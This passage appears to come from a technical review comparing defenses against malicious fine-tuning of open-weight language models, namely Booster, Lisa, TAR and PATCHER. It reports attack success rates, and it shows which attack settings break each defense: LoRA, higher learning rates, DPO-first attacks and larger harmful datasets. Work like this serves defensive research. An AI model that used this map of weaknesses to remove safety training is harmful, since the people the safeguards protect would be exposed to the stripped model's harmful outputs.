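*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), the TAR paper, reports a similar weakness. It tests TAR against 26 fine-tuning attacks on its biosecurity safeguards and 24 each on its chemical security and cybersecurity safeguards, varying the optimizer, learning rate, data, batch size and number of steps. TAR withstood a wide range of these attacks, while most of them defeated the other safeguards. But its protection varied against parameter-efficient fine-tuning (methods such as LoRA that train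 only a small number of weights) and against some learning rates outside the range used in its training.

Huang and colleagues respond that research on alignment-stage defenses should continue, even though these defenses may face unpredictable and sophisticated attacks. That seems fair, but "corner case" is a generous term for changing the learning rate or the way the weights are trained. These are ordinary choices for someone who controls the training, and they are rare only in a service where the provider rules them out.

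A suitably narrow claim for Booster is that it keeps the harmful score below 10 on SST2, AGNEWS and GSM8K when Llama2-7B is fine-tuned with LoRA for 20 epochs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ on 1,000 user examples, 10% of which are harmful examples from BeaverTails. This claim excludes AlpacaEval, where the score was 36.7, and full-parameter fine-tuning. Even within these limits, it may fail when the model samples its answers at random.

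### Combining Booster with Lisa

Huang and colleagues defended most effectively against larger attacks by adding a second defense during the user's training. They aligned Llama2-7B with Booster and then used Lisa for the fine-tuning. The table gives the harmful score, then the fine-tune accuracy, on GSM8K with 10% harmful data.

| User examples | Lisa | Booster | Booster and Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|
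| 500 | 4.4 / 8.6 | 3.6 / 13.7 | 1.4 / 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 / 11.8 | 9.5 / 18.1 | 2.0 / 13.6 |
| 1,500 | 9.1 / 14.4 | 18.1 / 19.0 | 2.1 / 15.4 |
| 2,000 | 9.8 / 16.1 | 38.5 / 21.3 | 2.0 / 16.1 |

The combination's harmful score hardly grew with the size of the dataset and didn't grow with the harmful ratio p. As p went from 5% to 20%, the score stayed between 1.6 and 2.1 and averaged 1.88, compared with 11.48 for Booster alone. Nguyen and colleagues got a similarly low average in their own rerun on three tasks.

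One possible explanation is that the two methods complement each other. Lisa repeatedly trains the model on safe answers, but the model can become less safe during the periods of training on the user's data in between. Booster slows the harmful learning during those periods. Neither paper tests this explanation directly.

The added safety comes with lower accuracy on Llama2-7B. Across the four harmful ratios, the combination averaged 13.83, about a quarter below Booster's 18.05 and also below the SFT baseline's 15.55. The loss was much smaller or absent on stronger models. With 1,000 user examples, the combination scored 61.1 on Gemma2-9B, where Booster alone scored 58.4, and 69.1 on Qwen2-7B, where Booster alone scored 70.0. The combination's harmful scores were 1.1 on Gemma2-9B and 1.7 on Qwen2-7B.

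Adding Lisa also gives up some of the advantages of an alignment-stage defense, since the provider has to change every customer's training.

Combining stages doesn't always help this much. *Antidote* combined Vaccine during alignment, Lisa during fine-tuning and its own pruning afterward, on SST2 with 5,000 user examples. The average harmful score was 62.7 with all three, compared with 63.4 for pruning alone and 61.0 for Vaccine with pruning. These were the weakly aligned models from the learning-rate tests, so there may have been little safety to preserve.

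Lisa's harmful score in *Antidote* rose from 52.3 to 77.3 across the range of learning rates. Ham and colleagues tested a tuned version of Lisa on LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and found that it handled larger datasets better than higher proportions of harmful data. With 10% harmful data, its score stayed between 23 and 27 as the dataset grew from 500 to 2,500 examples. The score was about 50 when 30% of the data was harmful and 73.5 when all of it was, not far below the 81.0 of an undefended model.

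Booster might make up for some of this, but the published tests of the combination use at most 20% harmful data, all of it from BeaverTails, and only a learning rate of 10⁻⁵.

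## Training against longer simulated attacks

Booster trains a model against one simulated harmful step, but the standard attack takes 2,000. An attacker who holds the weights can take as many steps as their computing budget allows and can change every weight, while most of the results so far come from LoRA. Two defenses, TAR and PATCHER, simulate longer attacks on all of a model's weights. The main difficulty is the amount of computation, because simulating hundreds of harmful steps before every update would make alignment hundreds of times longer.

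### When the attacker keeps training

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveys fifteen defenses and concludes that each protects a model only against a limited attack, such as a bounded shift in activations or a short simulated attack. The defender has to set that limit before release, and the attacker can then exceed it.

They tested six of the defenses, including Vaccine and Booster, on four chat models. Their attack trained LoRA matrices on 9,000 harmful pairs from BeaverTails for 3,375 steps, with no benign data, at three learning rates. In all 72 runs, the defended model was more harmful at the end of the attack than at release. Harmfulness rose by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1.

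Even a small increase in harmfulness makes a model "more harmful than at release", and the smallest increase was only 0.022. Comparing defended models with undefended ones is more informative. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model ended at 0.528. One defense, VAA, kept Zephyr-7B below 0.07 throughout, but at release that model averaged 42.5% on four general benchmarks, compared with 66.4% for the undefended Zephyr.

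Zloczower and colleagues show that defenses built on short simulated attacks weaken under long training. They did not vary the length of any simulated attack, so their results don't show whether longer simulations would produce more durable defenses.

### TAR's 64-step attacks

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa and colleagues start from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training, and train it against attacks of 64 full-parameter steps. Each update of the model's weights θ works as follows.

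1. Copy the weights and fine-tune the copy on harmful data for 64 steps.
2. At several points along the way, compute a tamper-resistance loss L_TR, which is low if the attacked copy is still safe.
3. Compute a retain loss on ordinary text with the original weights.
4. Discard the copy and update θ with the gradients of both losses.

The objective is to minimize

λ_TR · E[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ),

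where E is an average over simulated attacks with different data and learning rates. The retain loss preserves general ability. It adds the usual cross-entropy on ordinary text to the squared distance between the model's hidden activations on that text and the activations it had before this training began.

An exact gradient of L_TR would account for how a small change in θ alters all 64 attack steps. Tamirisa and colleagues instead treat the attack as a fixed displacement of the weights. They compute the gradient at the attacked weights and apply it to the original ones, much as Booster does for its single step.

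They also save time by reusing each attack. The first steps of a 64-step attack are themselves a shorter attack, so computing L_TR every four steps gives 16 attacks from one run. Even so, 750 updates require 48,000 simulated steps, and training an eight-billion-parameter model this way took eight 80 GB GPUs.

### Choosing a loss for the attacked model

The obvious way to train for tamper resistance is to raise the cross-entropy on harmful answers after a simulated attack. When Huang and colleagues tried this with one simulated step while developing Booster, training collapsed. Tamirisa and colleagues found that, even with a cap on the loss, the model learned to make the attacker's loss spike in the first few steps but not in later ones, where it stayed low. An attacker could therefore succeed by training for longer.

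For dangerous knowledge, they therefore maximize entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Unlike cross-entropy, entropy has an upper limit, so training can't keep raising it forever. The limit is the logarithm of the number of possible tokens, about 11.76 for Llama 3. With this objective, the attacker's loss eventually stayed high through all 64 steps.

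For refusals, the loss comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model to prefer one answer over another. This loss falls as the attacked copy becomes more likely to prefer a refusal over a harmful answer.

Huang and colleagues compare the two methods by reducing TAR to a single simulated step. In Booster's notation, TAR then minimizes f̃(w) − λ h(w − α∇h(w)), where f̃ is the retain loss and h is the entropy on harmful data. TAR trains the model to keep h high after the attack, while Booster only trains it to keep the harmful loss from falling much. A model can satisfy Booster's objective even if harmful answers are fairly probable from the start, which TAR's entropy loss would penalize.

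### What TAR protects and what it costs

Tamirisa and colleagues tested for dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25%. They measured general ability with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, leaving out subjects related to the restricted one. The table gives accuracy for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with WMDP scores averaged over all the attacks.

| Restricted subject | WMDP, undefended | WMDP, best earlier method | WMDP, TAR | MMLU, undefended | MMLU, TAR |
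|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 61.3 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 44.3 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 41.3 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

TAR kept accuracy on hazardous knowledge close to chance after attacks, while attacks recovered most of that knowledge under every earlier method. TAR also lowered MMLU accuracy by an average of 10.6 points before any attack. Lowering λ_TR from 4 to 1 reduced the MMLU loss in the biosecurity test from 12.6 points to 4.8, but WMDP accuracy after the attacks rose from 35.2 to 39.9.

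Tamirisa and colleagues trained models against simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, then attacked each model for 1,000 steps. The attacker's loss stayed high for longer when the simulated attack was longer. With 64 simulated steps, protection was consistent for about 500 steps of the real attack. After that, it depended on the order of the attacker's data.

The kind of attack mattered as well as its length. Early versions of TAR failed against an attacker who mixed phases of harmless and harmful training. Adding a 64-step version of this attack to the simulation lowered WMDP accuracy after the real attack from 58.7% to 29.7%. A defender can therefore patch a known weakness, but the original training had not covered this one.

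TAR did much less for refusals, which Vaccine and Booster try to protect. After Llama-3-8B-Instruct was fine-tuned on a small harmful dataset, the attack success rate (ASR) on jailbreak prompts was 63.9% with TAR and 72.5% without it. Before fine-tuning, the TAR model was easier to jailbreak than the original model, with an ASR of 31.4% compared with 14.7%. It also scored lower on MT-Bench, a test of conversation (6.3 compared with 8.1).

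There is encouraging but limited evidence that models defended with TAR can still learn harmless material. Fine-tuning the biosecurity model on economics texts raised its accuracy on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its WMDP accuracy rose by only two points. The experiment didn't include an undefended model for comparison, so it isn't clear whether TAR slowed the learning. Tamirisa and colleagues also warn that when TAR withstands an attack, the attacked model tends to lose general ability. A customer whose dataset happens to contain some restricted material could therefore end up with a damaged model.

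Sanyal, Ray and Mandal's *AntiDote* (2025), which is unrelated to the pruning defense *Antidote*, simulates attacks by training a second network to generate harmful LoRA weights, instead of fine-tuning a copy of the model. It trains the model to stay safe with those weights added. The defense is meant to resist full-parameter fine-tuning, although it trains only against low-rank changes. Neither Zloczower and colleagues nor the PATCHER paper tested this method.

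### PATCHER's reusable attack vector

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (Wen et al., 2026) describes PATCHER, which runs a long attack once and then trains against the result many times. Each round has three steps.

1. Copy the current weights θ and fine-tune the copy on harmful pairs for T steps, 300 by default.
2. Subtract θ from the attacked weights. The difference, δ, is the attack vector.
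3. Train θ on safe answers for k steps, 1,000 by default, keeping δ fixed and minimizing

α L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) L(θ).

L is the cross-entropy on safe answers to harmful requests. The first term trains the model to refuse after the attack, and the second trains it to refuse before the attack. The default α is 0.5, and the full procedure has 15 rounds. PATCHER uses harmful answers only to compute δ. It does not train the model to make them less probable, so it avoids the exploding loss that Huang and colleagues encountered.

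PATCHER limits the compute needed for long simulated attacks by reusing each attack across many defense steps. Its fifteen rounds contain 15,000 defense steps. Running a new 300-step attack before each defense step would take 4.5 million attack steps, but PATCHER runs one attack per round, for a total of 4,500. Each defense step needs two passes, one at θ and one at θ + δ, so the total is about 34,500 passes, or 2.3 times as many as 15,000 steps of SFT. The measured time was 2.25 times that of SFT.

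The table gives the alignment costs that Wen and colleagues measured.

| Method | Time (h) | GPU memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT baseline | 1.00 | 35.0 |
| Vaccine | 1.33 | 35.5 |
| Booster | 3.32 | 54.3 |
| TAR | 2.50 | 70.6 |
| PATCHER | 2.25 | 44.1 |
| PATCHER, parallel | 1.55 | 91.0 in total |

PATCHER took a third less time than Booster, even though it simulated attacks 300 times as long, because Booster computes a new harmful step for every update. The difference between PATCHER and TAR is larger per update than the total times in the table show. TAR made only 250 updates in 2.50 hours, or one every 36 seconds, while PATCHER made about two per second.

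The parallel version attacks recent copies of the model on one set of GPUs while training the defended model on another, so the attack vectors are slightly out of date. This barely changed the ASR on one set of test requests (19.0% compared with 18.2%) but raised it on another from 18.1% to 26.1%.

The choice of α matters because training can reduce the first term by raising the released model's loss on safe answers. Suppose a model has one weight w, its loss on safe answers is ½w², and the attack vector is δ = 1. With α = 1, training moves the weight to −1, and the attack then moves it to 0. The attacked model has a loss of 0, but the released model has a loss of 0.5. With α = 0.5, training moves the weight to −0.5, and both models have a loss of 0.125.

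Something similar seems to happen in real models. The ASR fell steadily as α rose, but when α was well above 0.5, the loss on safe answers was lower with the attack vector than without it. At α = 1, training was unstable and the released model could become incoherent.

### Two propositions about length and reuse

Wen and colleagues justify long simulations and reuse with two bounds on σ, the relative error of the training gradient. The ideal gradient is the exact gradient, with respect to θ, of the loss on safe answers after the real attack. σ is the distance between the gradient PATCHER uses and this ideal one, divided by the length of the ideal one.

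The first proposition concerns a simulation of T_train steps and a real attack of T_test steps. It makes these assumptions:

- The attacker uses plain gradient descent, with the same harmful data and learning rate η as the simulation.
- The gradients of the harmful and safe losses change at limited rates, M₋ and M₊.
- Over the part of the attack that the simulation leaves out, the harmful gradient is at most G times as long as the safe one.
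- The simulation is no longer than the real attack, and η is small.

Then

σ ≤ η [ M₋T_test + M₊G(T_test − T_train) ] + O(η²).

A longer simulation shrinks the second term, which disappears when the two lengths match. The first term remains because it comes from treating the attack as a fixed displacement.

The second proposition assumes equal lengths, T, and covers the case where the attack vector is k defense steps old. Reusing the old vector adds about η²M₋M₊Tk to the bound. After k steps, the weights have moved a distance proportional to ηk, and a new attack from there would differ from the old one by up to about ηM₋T times that distance. Multiplying the two gives the η² term, which is small if η is small and T and k are not too large.

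Experiments on reuse are roughly consistent with these results. The attack success rate on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, was 8.8% with k = 200, 11.0% with k = 500 and 18.2% with k = 1,000. The default, k = 1,000, uses the least compute of the three settings but is also the least safe.

The first proposition explains the results less well. For a 2,000-step attack, lengthening the simulation from one step to 300 shrinks the second term of the bound by only 15%, and further steps should help at the same rate. In practice, 50 steps gave little protection, the ASR fell quickly between 50 and 300 steps, and further gains were small. Wen and colleagues suggest that the simulated and real attacks diverge more as they get longer because they use different data.

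Another possible reason is that the simulation already processes about three quarters as many harmful examples as the main test attack, despite having far fewer steps. The simulation trains only on harmful pairs, four at a time, so its 300 steps process 1,200 of them, counting repeats. Only 20% of the attack's data is harmful, so its 2,000 steps process about 1,600 harmful examples.

### A full-parameter attack

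Wen and colleagues applied each defense to base models that had basic instruction training but no safety training. For their main test, they then fine-tuned every weight of the defended Qwen2.5-1.5B on 200 harmful BeaverTails pairs and 800 GSM8K problems for 2,000 steps, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. A judge model, Qwen3-Max, rated every answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The table gives the average ASR over five seeds on three sets of harmful requests.

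| Method | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT baseline | 56.0 | 38.8 | 58.6 |
| Vaccine | 72.6 | 48.5 | 71.7 |
| Booster | 57.4 | 43.4 | 63.9 |
| TAR | 91.2 | 79.6 | 93.5 |
| PATCHER | 18.2 | 18.1 | 26.5 |

PATCHER cut the baseline's ASR by more than half on all three sets. It solved 29.6% of GSM8K problems after fine-tuning, and Wen and colleagues report that it learned the task about as well as the baseline. Vaccine and Booster were less safe than ordinary SFT.

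The size of PATCHER's advantage depends heavily on the judge. Wen and colleagues had four other models score the same test. The table averages the ASR over the three sets of requests.

| Judge | SFT baseline | Vaccine | Booster | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 51.1 | 64.3 | 54.9 | 20.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.6 | 49.6 | 38.2 | 16.9 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 21.4 | 51.5 | 35.1 | 15.7 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 13.5 | 36.1 | 24.5 | 10.2 |
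| GLM-5.2 | 15.5 | 41.2 | 27.6 | 11.5 |

PATCHER had the lowest ASR with every judge, but its lead over SFT was 30 points with Qwen3-Max and only 3 to 6 points with the other judges. Most of the difference comes from the SFT model, whose ASR fell by more than half when the judge changed. A person labeled a sample of 650 answers, and about three quarters or more of those that Qwen3-Max had given a 5 were harmful. The results of this check aren't separated by method, so we can't tell whether Qwen3-Max was too harsh on the SFT model specifically. The evidence that Vaccine and Booster fail is stronger, since both did worse than SFT with all five judges.

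TAR's result is probably misleading. Wen and colleagues configured all the rival methods themselves, and they tuned the settings for Vaccine and Booster but not for TAR. They weighted TAR's tamper-resistance loss at 4.0 and used batches of four, whereas Tamirisa and colleagues used 0.1 and batches of 64 for refusals. On Llama3-8B, Wen and colleagues ran out of memory and used the published TAR model instead, which did better than SFT on two of the three sets of requests.

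### Larger models and other attacks

PATCHER also helped on larger models, though they remained less safe than smaller ones. It lowered the ASR on AdvBench from 56.2% to 33.1% with Qwen3-4B and from 90.7% to 56.4% with Llama3-8B, so the attacked Llama model still complied with more than half of the requests.

The source of the attacker's data mattered more. When the harmful pairs came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection related to BeaverTails, the ASR on AdvBench was 37.1% with PATCHER and 70.4% with SFT. When they came from Toxic-DPO, the rates were 71.4% and 76.1%. PATCHER did somewhat better against Toxic-DPO on the other two sets of requests, with an ASR 10 to 14 points below SFT's.

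Wen and colleagues also varied the attack to look for weaknesses. The table gives the average ASR over the three sets of requests, as scored by Qwen3-Max.

| Change to the attack | SFT baseline | Booster | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca instead of GSM8K | 48.8 | 70.7 | 42.8 |
| Learning rate 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 57.3 | 58.3 | 44.7 |
| Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.4 |
| RMSProp optimizer | 55.7 | 55.1 | 44.9 |
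| 20-step warm-up | 38.9 | 55.6 | 23.9 |
| DPO (β = 0.5), then SFT | 40.7 | 71.3 | 42.1 |
| LoRA, rank 32, 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| LoRA, rank 32, 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 67.5 | 62.7 | 61.0 |

PATCHER's lead over SFT was at most about 15 points in these tests, half its lead in the main test. Even adding a 20-step warm-up halved the lead, though raising the learning rate gradually over so few steps should hardly matter in a 2,000-step attack. The main test may therefore have been unusually favorable to PATCHER, at least with this judge.

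PATCHER gave no protection against the attack that began with DPO. That attack lowers the probability of the model's own refusals and raises that of harmful answers. PATCHER simulates only ordinary fine-tuning, and Wen and colleagues suggest adding other losses, learning rates and optimizers to the simulation. Each addition would require more attack steps, although reusing those steps would spread the computation over many updates.

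After a LoRA attack with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and rank 32, the PATCHER model solved 16.6% of GSM8K problems, far fewer than after full-parameter fine-tuning. Wen and colleagues think that a model trained to ignore limited changes to its weights may need larger changes to learn a task. But the SFT model, which had no such training, scored 16.0%, so LoRA itself may be the main limit. Their explanation fits Booster better, since it scored only 8.0%. Vaccine was the most accurate at 29.1% and also the least safe.

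PATCHER held up well when the attacker trained for more steps on the same data, and its lead over SFT stayed roughly constant, but its protection weakened as the fine-tuning dataset grew. Wen and colleagues suspect that larger datasets move the weights along more varied paths, which a limited number of attack vectors can't cover. Their main test used 200 harmful pairs, compared with 9,000 in the attacks by Zloczower and colleagues, who tested neither PATCHER nor TAR.
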